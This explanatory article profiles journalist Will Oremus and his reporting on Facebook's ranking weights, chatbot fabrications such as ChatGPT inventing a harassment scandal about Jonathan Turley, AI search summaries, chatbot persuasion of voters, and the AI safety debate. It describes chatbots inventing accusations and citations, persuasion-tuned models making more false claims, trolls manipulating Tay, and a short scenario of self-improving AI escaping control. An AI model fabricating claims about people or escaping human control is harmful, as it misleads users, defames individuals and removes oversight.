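# Will Oremus on AI hype, technology platforms and the AI safety debate

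## Who Will Oremus is and how he reported on Facebook's ranking algorithm

Will Oremus is an American journalist who has covered technology and its role in society since 2012. He grew up in Columbus, Ohio, where his first full-time job was in a call center, helping people fix their dial-up internet connections. He studied philosophy at Stanford and politics at Columbia, and early in his career he was a local reporter for the Palo Alto Daily News. At the online magazine Slate, he was senior technology writer and co-host of the podcast "If Then". He then moved to OneZero, the science and technology publication of the blogging company Medium, where he wrote a weekly newsletter, "Pattern Matching". The Washington Post hired him in May 2021. These details come from a staff memo that Roush (2021) reprinted in *Washington Post hires Oremus as tech news analysis reporter*.

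According to Talking Biz News, a site that covers business journalists, he started at the Post that June and later co-wrote its technology policy newsletter, "Tech 202", with Cristiano Lima-Strong. At the end of March 2026, *The Atlantic hires Oremus to cover tech* (Roush, 2026) reported his move to the magazine.

The Post hired him as a technology news analysis writer, a new role. American newspapers conventionally limit news reporters to what happened and what the people involved say about it, so a judgment in a news story normally comes from a source. A news analysis writer may make his own judgments, for example that a company's explanation does not fit its conduct, or that a small rule change matters more than it seems to. Editors still expect him to argue from reported facts, and they leave endorsements and calls to pass a bill to the opinion pages. Readers of Oremus therefore have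 to check in each article whether a claim is his own or a source's.

At the Post, he reported on AI, including the false statements chatbots make. A chatbot is a product, such as ChatGPT, that lets people converse with a large language model. Large language models are programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write and answer questions. One false statement he covered was a harassment scandal that ChatGPT made up about the law professor Jonathan Turley. He also covered the AI industry's push to scan millions of books. Before covering AI, he had spent years reporting on ranking algorithms, an older kind of software that scores posts or pages to determine which ones a user sees first.

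### Inside the News Feed

Oremus visited the News Feed team at Facebook's headquarters in Menlo Park, California, for *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed*, which Slate published in January 2016. The News Feed is the scrolling list of posts users see when they open Facebook. Tom Alison, its director of engineering, told him what the software did and why, but not what the code looked like.

The software began by gathering everything that a user's friends, groups and followed pages had posted in the past week. That came to more than 1,500 posts for the average user and could reach 10,000 for someone with several hundred friends. It then used hundreds of variables to predict how likely the user was to click, like, comment on, share or hide each post, or mark it as spam, and combined those predictions into a single "relevancy score". Finally, it sorted the posts by score, and most users would only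 ever see the top few hundred.

Alison used five numbers on a whiteboard to show that sorting is a beginner's exercise in computer science. The hard part is producing the score. Oremus argued that the intelligence behind the scoring software was "fundamentally human", because employees chose the data that went in, what the software could do with it and what they wanted to come out.

The largest of those choices was the feed's goal. When Facebook launched the feed in 2006, its engineers guessed at what would interest people, favoring recent posts and posts that mentioned many of a user's friends. The like button arrived three years later and gave them something to count. Publishers soon learned to write posts that begged for likes, and by late 2013 the feed's managers worried that people were clicking "like" more often but enjoying Facebook less. Chris Cox, the executive who had shaped the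 feed, gave Oremus the example of a tragic post that a reader is glad to have read but doesn't want to "like". Cox and his colleagues decided instead to show each user the posts that he or she would put at the top if asked, even if that meant fewer clicks in the short run. The article's main point is that they could not have derived this goal from data, however much they had.

Other changes were small. Facebook's data scientists noticed that 5 percent of users did 85 percent of the hiding, and that some of these people hid nearly every post, including ones they had liked. They were clearing their feeds, much as people archive email, but the software had counted each hide as a sign of dislike. An engineer, Sami Tas, wrote an exception that gave less weight to hides from this group. Even this change went through an offline simulation, a trial on a few employees and another on a small fraction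 of users before the team discussed the results at a weekly meeting. Facebook also kept some users on the old version for weeks or months to catch slower effects.

To learn what it couldn't from clicks, Facebook hired several hundred residents of Knoxville, Tennessee, in summer 2014 to come to an office every day and write a short paragraph about each story in their feeds. Within months it had expanded the panel to a representative national sample working from home, and in 2015 it began recruiting overseas. The panel's responses led Facebook to change its ranking formula. Max Eulenstein, a product manager, suspected that the time a user spent looking at a story indicated interest, although people also stare at things that horrify them. The panelists' ratings supported his idea, provided that the software compared that time with what the same user spent on other stories and allowed for slow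 connections. In June 2015 Facebook announced that it would boost stories that users lingered on.

Nearly all of Oremus's account comes from what Facebook employees told him after the company gave him access. Their statements are good evidence of how the team worked and understood its job, but weaker evidence for the team's belief that the feed was getting better. Facebook was then showing some users two posts side by side and asking which they preferred, and it would say only that the algorithm's order matched their choice "sometimes".

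### Five points for an angry face

The Slate article included the fact that Facebook combined its predictions into one score, but not how much each prediction counted. Figures became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager turned whistleblower, gave internal documents to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Using these documents, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Post on October 26 that, starting in 2017, the ranking algorithm had counted an emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as worth five likes.

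The Wall Street Journal had already described the wider point system that Facebook introduced at the start of 2018 to reward what it called meaningful social interactions. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that a like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz reported for CNN that a comment of about five different words could count as significant, and that Facebook scaled the total by how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.3 for strangers.

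Suppose ten people react angrily to one post and thirty people like another. The first post earns 10 × 5 = 50 points and the second earns 30 × 1 = 30, so the first scores higher. If the ten are strangers to the person who posted, their 50 points shrink to 15 and the second post scores higher. One significant comment is worth 30 points, as much as the thirty likes.

In practice, the software has to rank a post before the user reacts to it, so, according to the Slate account, it uses the likelihood of each reaction. If it puts the chance of a like at 10 percent and the chance of an angry reaction at 4 percent, the like adds 0.1 to the post's score. The angry reaction adds 0.2, even though it is less likely, because it has five times the weight of a like.

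One Facebook employee asked early on whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Nieman Lab (2021), the Harvard site on the news business, highlighted the Post's finding that Facebook usually dealt with a bad post by cutting its score, often by half, but set no ceiling on scores. The average post scored a few hundred points and a few posts reached a billion, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. A post with a billion points would therefore stay at the top even after its score was halved.

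Facebook lowered the weights in stages, but accounts of the earlier stages conflict. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* retells the Post's timeline, in which Facebook cut "angry" to four points in 2018. Metz quotes a staff member who wrote in December 2019 that all reactions still counted the same. The later changes are undisputed. In 2020 Facebook cut "angry" to 1.5 points and then, that autumn, to zero, while "love" and "sad" settled at two points and "haha" and "wow" at 1.5. In the example above, the ten angry reactions would now earn nothing. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall. This result matters because it comes from an actual change to the feed, and because fear of losing activity had been the main argument for leaving such weights alone.

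Techdirt, whose writer admires Oremus, complained that the headline, "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'", led readers to think Facebook had singled out anger, when "love" carried the same weight. Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, added that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, a ratio of about 25 to one. Both points are correct, and they rule out the reading that Facebook set out to promote rage. They don't refute the finding about misinformation, because equal weights can still lift bad posts if those posts draw the angry reactions.

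Oremus replied that the bigger story was how "arbitrary initial decisions, set by humans for business reasons" become entrenched. Techdirt preferred that story but doubted that they had, given how often Facebook had revised the numbers. Facebook took three years to go from five points to zero, and whether that seems quick or slow depends on what one thinks the company knew in 2017.

A former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who worked on harmful content, raised a different problem in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. Many of the leaked documents were posts on an internal message board where anyone could comment on anything, and because the names were blacked out, reporters could not easily tell decision-makers from bystanders. This weakens the quotations from worried employees as evidence, but it doesn't affect the weights and test results.

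### Power and responsibility at OneZero

Between the two Facebook investigations, Oremus wrote for OneZero, where he argued more openly. *Amazon Is Watching* (Oremus, 2019) criticized a company that the public trusted far more than Facebook. Amazon sold Echo speakers that listened in living rooms, Ring doorbell cameras whose owners could share footage with the police, and face recognition software that it marketed to police departments. Oremus granted that each had good uses, but he objected that one company had all three, worked closely with the police and intelligence agencies, and treated misuse as somebody else's problem. He supported the last point with statements from Amazon's executives. Werner Vogels, the chief technology officer, had told the BBC that the responsible use of face recognition was "not my decision to make". When Oremus asked an Alexa vice president on "If Then" to name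 one valid privacy concern about Amazon, the vice president could not think of any.

Amazon replied that customers could review and delete their recordings. Earlier that year, it had written that it had received no reports of police misusing its face recognition. The article's predictions are less well supported because they rely on patent filings, and Oremus himself warned that patents do not reveal what a company will build. He concluded that regulation might be the best defense.

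*Facebook chucked its own rulebook to ban Trump* (Oremus, 2021) came out in January 2021, just after the riot at the US Capitol. Oremus did not oppose Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, and thought there was a good case for having imposed it sooner. But he objected that it had no clear basis in Facebook's published policies and overturned four years of the company's own justifications. Because it came hours after Congress certified Joe Biden's victory, he read it as "deference to power". The timing also fits Mark Zuckerberg's explanation that the riot had made it too risky to let the president keep posting.

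Pixel Envy's *The President of the United States Was Kicked Off Facebook Yesterday* quotes Oremus arguing that platforms may weigh newsworthiness against public safety, as media organizations do every day, provided they admit it. He thinks platforms avoid admitting it because that would draw attention to how much power a few companies hold over public speech.

### Who edits the feed

That passage and the Facebook reporting share the idea that a company makes an editorial decision when it chooses a ranking formula, even if nobody there picks individual stories. Those decisions mattered more as the audience grew. In another article for the Post, Oremus wrote that the News Feed algorithm arguably did more than any government or media owner to shape what people see and share online.

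Facebook has long rejected the comparison. Cox and his colleagues told Oremus in 2016 that they based their standard on users' preferences and tried to keep their own judgment out of it. Greg Marra, a product manager for the feed, had made a similar argument two years earlier, and Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, responded in *Facebook's phony claim that "you're in charge"* (PressThink, 2014). Rosen accepted that Marra's team did not choose the day's top stories as a front-page editor does. But he argued that the formula still followed a rule Facebook had set, and he asked where users' controls were if they were the editors.

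By 2021 Facebook was defending particular weights. A spokeswoman told Metz that the 2018 system was based on substantial research, and Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Facebook told the Post that it was still working to reduce the spread of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions. The company could also have cited a finding from its own experiments, quoted in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin. An employee found that people used Facebook less as soon as it switched ranking off.

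These are fair replies to anyone who thinks that Facebook's engineers hand-pick stories or caused American polarization, but they do not address Oremus's claim about who sets the goal and the weights. Hagey and Horwitz report that in April 2020 staff proposed to stop boosting posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares, and that Zuckerberg would not launch the change if it greatly reduced meaningful social interactions. That July, when employees had to choose between zero and half a point for an angry face, they asked the communications department which number would be more "externally defendable".

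## Hype, false statements and search: his reporting on chatbots

Unlike Facebook's ranking algorithm, which chose among posts that people had written, a chatbot composes its own text, and that text is fluent whether or not it is true. This fluency encourages AI hype, meaning claims about what AI does or will do that go beyond the evidence available at the time. It also makes it hard to spot fabrications, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. The industry usually calls them hallucinations.

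### What the Turing test measures

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, the Post's Nitasha Tiku reported that Google engineer Blake Lemoine believed the company's LaMDA software had become sentient. LaMDA was a family of large language models built for conversation. Lemoine had asked it about its identity and moral values, and the answers convinced him. Google put him on paid leave, rejected the claim and fired him in July. Most of the researchers who commented agreed with Google that LaMDA was not sentient.

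Oremus's analysis, *Google's AI passed a famous test* (2022), appeared six days after Tiku's story. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. The judge considers only how closely the answers resemble a person's, not whether they are correct. A machine can therefore pass by imitating someone who understands, and Oremus argued that the test really measures deception. He wrote on social media that passing it "should be considered a red flag instead of an achievement". He also pointed readers to Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's work on AI ethics and had warned the company two years earlier that people might think its AI was sentient.

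LaMDA never formally took the test, since Lemoine knew he was talking to software and no human was competing with it. That makes the episode more worrying, because even an engineer who knew this was convinced. Fortune (2022) reported that some researchers partly blamed the companies, which had made inflated claims about very large language models.

When a later study announced that language models had passed a Turing test, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made much the same argument as Oremus. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus called the Turing test a test of human gullibility. But *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes people who take a pass as a sign of thinking. Oremus's argument shows that a listener's impression is poor evidence for or against machine understanding. Working programs and valid proofs are better evidence because people can check them, and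 the models of 2026 produce both far more reliably than LaMDA could.

### The professor and the trip to Alaska

In spring 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was studying false accusations by chatbots. He asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and asked for "at least five examples, together with quotes from relevant newspaper articles". One of its five examples involved Jonathan Turley, a law professor and regular media commentator. According to ChatGPT, Turley had made sexually suggestive comments to a student and tried to touch the student on a class trip to Alaska. It cited a March 2018 Washington Post article as its source.

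Pranshu Verma and Oremus reported the story that April in The Washington Post's *ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal and named a real law prof* (2023). The class had never gone to Alaska, the Post had never published such an article, and Turley said nobody had ever accused him of harassing a student. ChatGPT's answer also placed him at Georgetown instead of George Washington University. Turley later said three of the five stories were clearly false, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Falsely Accused Me Of Sexually Harassing A Student*.

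Turley had asked news organizations for corrections before, but this time there was no reporter or editor to contact and no published page to correct. ChatGPT had composed the accusation for a single user, and nobody at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had written or approved it. OpenAI told the Post that it tried to be transparent about the risk of inaccurate answers and was making progress on accuracy. It also seems to have dealt with this answer, because ChatGPT had stopped naming Turley by the time the Post's reporters tried the prompt.

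They then gave the same prompt to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology and could search the web. Bing repeated the accusation. Its sources were the USA Today article in which Turley had explained that the accusation was false and several summaries of that article. Oremus warned in a social media thread that simply connecting chatbots to the internet would lead to more cases in which "one AI's false claim becomes another's documented fact".

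### How a model produces a false citation

A large language model writes by repeatedly adding a likely next piece of text to what is already there. Suppose a user has asked for newspaper quotes, and the answer so far names a professor and an accusation. In the model's training text, such passages often continue with a newspaper's name, a date and a quotation, so the model produces "The Washington Post", then a plausible month and year, then a sentence that sounds like a news report. Unless the developers have connected the model to a search tool, nothing in this process checks that the article exists. Real and invented citations are produced in the same way, so they look the same.

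An ethicist repeated the experiment for the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *ChatGPT has a sexual harassment problem* (2023) and kept getting invented cases by asking for more examples. The lists included academics who had published on sexual ethics but had not been publicly accused of anything. Their names probably came up because they often appeared near the subject they had written about.

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of Southern California, calls invented sources "hallucitations". She told The Washington Post that a journalist had contacted her after ChatGPT recommended her as a source and gave a fake article title, publication date and quotes. A search tool makes invented sources less likely, but it did not stop Bing from reversing the meaning of Turley's article, which was real.

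### Was the prompt a trap?

Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law, argued in *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* (2023) that Turley had pushed his way into a story about AI, and that the Post would probably have ignored the story if the invented article had carried another newspaper's name. He also thought that Volokh's prompts looked designed to produce false answers. A chatbot that guesses what the user wants will supply five examples when asked for five, he wrote, even if one of them is made up. He also asked how many searches Volokh had run before getting this result.

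Turley's desire for publicity doesn't affect whether the accusation was false. The complaint about the prompt is more serious, and Oremus partly shared it. He wrote in his thread that he was generally "not that big on" stories about making an AI say something bad, because software designed to please users will usually produce what they ask for. But he worried that many people were using chatbots for research.

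Volokh's request was close to ordinary research. He did not mention Turley or ask for fiction, and a student writing a paper could send the same prompt without knowing whether five real cases existed. People who do not seem to have been testing anything, such as the journalist who contacted Crawford, also received fabrications. In Australia, ChatGPT gave a constituent of Brian Hood, a regional mayor, the false answer that Hood had been in prison for bribery, when he had been the whistleblower in the case. Patrice's question about the number of searches still matters, because a few striking failures cannot show how often an ordinary question gets a false answer.

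Hood threatened to sue OpenAI but later dropped the matter. In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters did sue, after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights group. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. The journalist had not believed the answer, ChatGPT warned its users about errors, and Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damage. That August, Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck, who complained that its chatbot had falsely placed him at the Capitol riot. A settlement sets no precedent, and the Georgia ruling depended heavily on the facts of the case. Someone who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's fabrication would have a stronger case than Walters did.

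### When Google writes the answer

A conventional search engine gives users a ranked list of links to web pages. They choose a page, see who published it and read it. In May 2024 Google began showing American users AI Overviews above that list. These are answers that a language model writes, largely by summarizing web pages. Users now get Google's version of what the pages say and have less reason to open them.

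Google's executives presented the feature as ready for general use, but Oremus (2024) wrote in *Google's AI answers could come back to bite it* that factual errors in such answers were "actually quite common". He cited an error that Nilay Patel of the Verge had noticed in Google's own demonstration. A user filmed a camera with a stuck lever and asked what was wrong, and one of the suggested solutions was to open the back and take out the film, which would have ruined the photos.

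Most of the article, which ran in the Post's Tech 202 newsletter, is about who is legally liable for more serious mistakes. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act had long protected Google from lawsuits over harmful information on the sites it linked to. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Oremus that the protection probably would not cover an AI summary that misstates what a page says, because Google would then be the source of the error. He also said courts had generally sided with Google when it summarized or quoted a page accurately and linked to it. Google's liability may therefore depend on how closely an answer follows its sources and whether it credits them.

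Oremus did not say which outcome he preferred. Adam Thierer of the R Street think tank told him that lawsuits could crush small AI companies unless Congress extended Section 230 to AI. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, thought liability could be useful if it pushed search engines to keep sending people to other websites. Publishers need those visits to survive, and AI answers depend on their work.

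The same week, Oremus's colleagues Gerrit De Vynck and Cat Zakrzewski reported a forecast by the research firm Gartner that search engines would send 25 percent less traffic to the web by 2026, as Sherwood News noted. Measurements since then support the fear about traffic. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cited an estimate by the data firm Similarweb that worldwide search traffic fell 15 percent in the year to July 2025. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) cited Similarweb figures showing larger falls at individual sites, about 30 percent at CNN and about 40 percent at Business Insider and HuffPost.

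A site can lose visitors for many reasons, so comparing searches with and without an AI summary gives a better measure of the summaries' effect. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Americans clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of searches that showed an AI summary and in 15 percent of those that did not. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, reported a much larger effect. According to Campaign Asia's *The weather is changing*, DMG's usual click rate on desktop computers was 25.2 percent, and it fell by 89 percent, to less than 3 percent, when an AI Overview appeared. DMG gave this figure to a British regulator while asking for action against Google, so it had a reason to choose a dramatic one. Pew had no such interest, but AI summaries tend to appear for questions that a short answer can settle, and people might have clicked less on those anyway.

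Google says its AI tools create "new opportunities for content and businesses to be discovered", as Fortune (2025) reported alongside evidence that up to 80 percent of searches with AI Overviews end without a click. In May 2026, Google announced what it called the biggest change to its search bar in 25 years, according to Digiday's *Publishers brace themselves for the zero-click era amid Google's AI search overhaul*. It did not make AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, the default.

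Errors like those Bing made in 2023 also persist. CJR found that Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, had put the AI-written headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on an article that reported the opposite. Google replied that such lines were only titles for trending topics.

### Chatbots that change voters' minds

In December 2025 Oremus covered two studies, published on the same day, of whether conversations with chatbots change people's political views. In one, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles to short conversations with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and measured their preferences before and after.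 In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly four points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about one and a half points toward him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved about ten points. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

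The second study, in Science, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Additional training for persuasion made a model up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions added up to 27 percent. These gains are relative, so a 51 percent gain would take a model that moved opinion by 6 points to about 9. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, mattered less, and so did the model's size. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the gain from size at about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power.

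The persuasive models worked by supplying large amounts of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not "more compelling than truth". Accuracy seems to fall because a model pushed to produce more and more facts also produces more false ones. In the election study, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had instructed them to be truthful.

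Both studies tested people who had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot. Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign. Voters can scroll past a campaign's chatbot, and those who do not know its purpose may be less on guard.

Research comparing AI's persuasiveness with people's has moved quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public, so the artificial setting of such studies is becoming a weaker reason to dismiss their results.

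### The cost of every chat

In June 2023, Oremus reported on whether companies could afford to offer chatbots at all. His Washington Post article *AI chatbots lose money every time you use them* (2023) described costs so high that companies were holding back their best models. The computer scientist Tom Goldstein told him that better models existed than the ones the public was using, and that companies might avoid some of the false and biased answers if cost didn't matter. Axbom (2023) quoted the article's statement that a single chat could cost up to 1,000 times as much as a simple Google search.

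A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for computing every time someone uses it. Oremus explained in Marketplace's *Costs of AI spur quest for a cheaper chatbot* (2023) that the computing cost eventually dwarfs the training cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had estimated that a conversation cost a few cents. At three cents each, one conversation for each of ChatGPT's 100 million users would cost $3 million. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic refused to discuss their costs with Oremus.

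Oremus concluded that the companies were subsidizing the AI boom while they fought for market share, and that they would eventually have to raise prices, run cheaper models or sell advertising. He was right about the advertising. Altman had not wanted ads in ChatGPT, but in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test them. OpenAI is still subsidizing the boom by spending more than it earns, although its revenue has grown enormously and ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*.

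Revenue elsewhere has grown too. Microsoft has put its AI revenue at $37 billion a year and Amazon at $15 billion, both calculated by multiplying a single month by twelve. In *AI Is Too Expensive*, published in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, the AI critic Ed Zitron objects that such figures reveal little about a full year, and argues that the largest cloud companies will never earn back what they are spending on AI. His objection is fair, but missing accounts are not enough to show that the companies will never recover their spending. The figures do show that customers now pay for AI on a scale that nobody could take for granted in 2023.

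Chatbots improved faster than Oremus expected, as engineers found ways to make models better and cheaper to run at the same time. He had predicted that the biggest short-term effect of high costs would be slower improvement, because companies would work on making chatbots cheaper instead of more truthful. He noted that free users of ChatGPT did not get GPT-4, which made up fewer falsehoods, and his sources doubted that a free version would ever match what businesses could buy. Paying customers still get the strongest models, but within a year OpenAI had given free users limited access to GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than either.

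He also suggested that cheap open-source models might become half or two-thirds as good as the leading ones. That was too cautious, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a freely downloadable model that came close to the best American systems on many tests.

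## The AI safety dispute, the OpenAI board crisis and AI law in Washington

Cost was one reason companies kept their best models to themselves. Before ChatGPT, the largest technology companies also feared embarrassment. In January 2023, Oremus and his Post colleagues Nitasha Tiku and Gerrit De Vynck described how ChatGPT changed how those companies weighed that risk. Their article, *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

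### The race after ChatGPT

The caution came from public failures. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after trolls got it to call for a race war. Meta withdrew Galactica, which summarized scientific research badly, after three days in November 2022. Before launching a product or publishing research, Meta employees had to answer questions about the risks, including how outsiders might misinterpret the work. Google employees had proposed a chat function for search for years, but a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links and could make Google liable if it was harmful.

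Meta released a chatbot, Blenderbot, three months before ChatGPT, but few people noticed it. It changed the subject when a user asked about religion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe". ChatGPT would write a prayer for a rabbi to deliver to Congress, and it had more than a million users within five days.

Blenderbot is an awkward example of caution, because it also made racist comments and Meta left it up. LeCun also had an obvious interest in blaming Meta's caution rather than its technology. But Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, also told the reporters that OpenAI's technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* (2023) later reported that Google's internal progress had matched or exceeded OpenAI's before ChatGPT came out.

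According to Riedl, OpenAI's real advantage was the two years it had spent collecting feedback from the public, such as a "thumbs down" for a bad answer, and using it to train its models. A company that waited therefore missed out on improvements as well as publicity. Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. Meta employees circulated memos asking for faster approvals, and some of Google's best researchers left for start-ups.

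The argument's last step is that this pressure overrode safety review. The article was cautious about this, saying only that the rush was "potentially" sweeping safety concerns aside, based on interviews with six current and former Google and Meta employees. Two months later De Vynck and Oremus reported, in an article that the news site Prasashan republished, that Microsoft, Twitter and Twitch had all cut teams working on AI ethics. The cuts fit the argument but had other causes. Elon Musk was dismissing three-quarters of Twitter's staff at the time, and Twitch was laying off about 400 people. Microsoft said that fewer than ten people had lost their jobs and that hundreds still worked on responsible AI.

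Fortune (2023) cited more direct evidence, a recording of a Microsoft vice president telling workers that the company's leaders were applying "very, very high" pressure to get the latest models to customers. But he said this in late 2022, and ChatGPT didn't come out until November 30 of that year, so some of the pressure may have predated its release.

Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired after a dispute over a paper criticizing large language models, doubted that there had been much safety review to override. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she told the reporters. In her view, Google had been slow because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation, and ChatGPT gave it one. Much of the article's evidence supports her, since the delays it describes came in good part from worries about publicity, advertising and liability. The article also reports that some researchers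 agreed with OpenAI's argument for moving quickly, which was that a company can discover real-world harms only by releasing its tools to the public.

### Too smart or too dumb

People who worried about AI also disagreed with one another, and their labels are easy to confuse. A doomer thinks advanced AI could well kill or disempower humanity; the label is often unfriendly. An accelerationist wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible and opposes most limits on it. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good. It has funded much work on AI risk, but many of its members care mainly about global poverty or animal welfare, and plenty of people who fear extinction from AI don't belong to it.

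Critics such as Gebru focus on harms that AI systems already cause, including biased decisions and fabrications like the one about Jonathan Turley. Unlike accelerationists, they usually want more regulation, but they don't base their case for it on the risk of extinction, as doomers do.

Oremus gave his own view of this divide in May 2023, three days after Sam Altman testified to a Senate committee about the dangers of AI. In an interview for On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, he distinguished "AI safety", which concerns how to stop a very intelligent system from going rogue, from "AI ethics", which concerns how people might misuse AI or how it might deceive them. The safety group fears that AI will get too smart, while the ethics group fears that it is "too dumb, for lack of a better word", and that people will trust it with work it can't do.

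Oremus said it would be "foolish" to claim that a super smart AI could never do serious harm. But he objected that attention to what AI might do someday was drawing attention away from its current failings, just when companies in almost every industry were deciding what to hand over to it. He worried about patients who would ask a chatbot medical questions without knowing whether its developers had trained it on a reputable site or on "some conspiracy quack's blog". He also mentioned BuzzFeed, which was investing in AI while closing its news division and had told him that the two decisions were unrelated. Oremus thought one could "connect the dots", although online publishers had been laying off reporters for years for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

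Oremus also argued that the warnings benefit the executives who make them. An executive who says that his technology could destroy the world, and that he is here to help, gets to strike what Oremus called a "hero pose". Altman invited regulation in general but resisted particular kinds. He played down the idea that companies should need artists' consent to train on their work, sidestepped a proposal to disclose training data, and did not think AI companies should be liable when a model misleads someone. Each of these rules would have burdened OpenAI. This is the best part of Oremus's case, because anyone can check it against the testimony.

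He was less fair about the witness list. He complained that the committee had asked "the industry folks" to explain the harms and had not invited the former Google researchers who first warned the public about large language models. But one witness, Gary Marcus, was an academic and a persistent critic of the industry, and Oremus credited him with the demand for data transparency.

In its online listing for the interview, WNYC went further than Oremus did, stating flatly that speculative fears "are obscuring current issues". Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, had come close to that position in the article on layoffs. Oremus does not appear to have published his own estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

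People who take that risk seriously can fairly easily answer the charge that their warnings are marketing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google so that he could speak freely about losing control of AI, so his warnings are hard to explain as promotion for Google's products. Musk was warning about AI years before he had his own AI company. Even if Altman's motives were entirely commercial, that would show only that he is a poor witness and wouldn't change how large the danger is.

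Their answer on attention starts with how a disaster might happen. A system that rivaled people at every kind of intellectual work could also do AI research. It could help build a better successor, which could do the same, until nobody was able to control the result. Developers normally fix a model after it fails in public, as OpenAI seems to have done with the answer about Turley. That method doesn't work for a failure that nobody survives, so the preparation has to come before there is clear evidence of danger. The argument doesn't require any exotic philosophy, since the people at risk include everyone now alive.

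The main question is whether concern about one kind of harm takes attention from the other. Some ideas from the 2023 hearing, such as licensing models and testing them against benchmarks, could address both. The clearest example of Congress acting on AI in the following two years, the Take It Down Act, dealt with sexual deepfakes, a present harm. That is only one law, but it is hard to find a measure against bias or fabrication that failed because senators were focused on extinction. Oremus's description of the extinction scenario as "far-off" is also harder to defend now, because the models of late 2026 can do far more than those he was discussing.

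The philosopher Émile Torres raised a different objection in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, just after the OpenAI board crisis. Torres argued that doomers and accelerationists are closer to each other than either group admits. On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres wrote, the two would be an inch apart, and both would be about three feet from AI ethics.

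Torres's real target is longtermism, the branch of effective altruism that gives great moral weight to people who might live in the distant future. Longtermists reason that if humanity spreads through space, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, so extinction now would prevent trillions of lives. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the "effective accelerationism" movement, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero", but he also wants civilization to spread to the stars with AI's help. Longtermists want to maximize value and Verdon wants to maximize energy use, but both accept that our descendants may not be biological. Verdon has said the movements "align on quite a few things".

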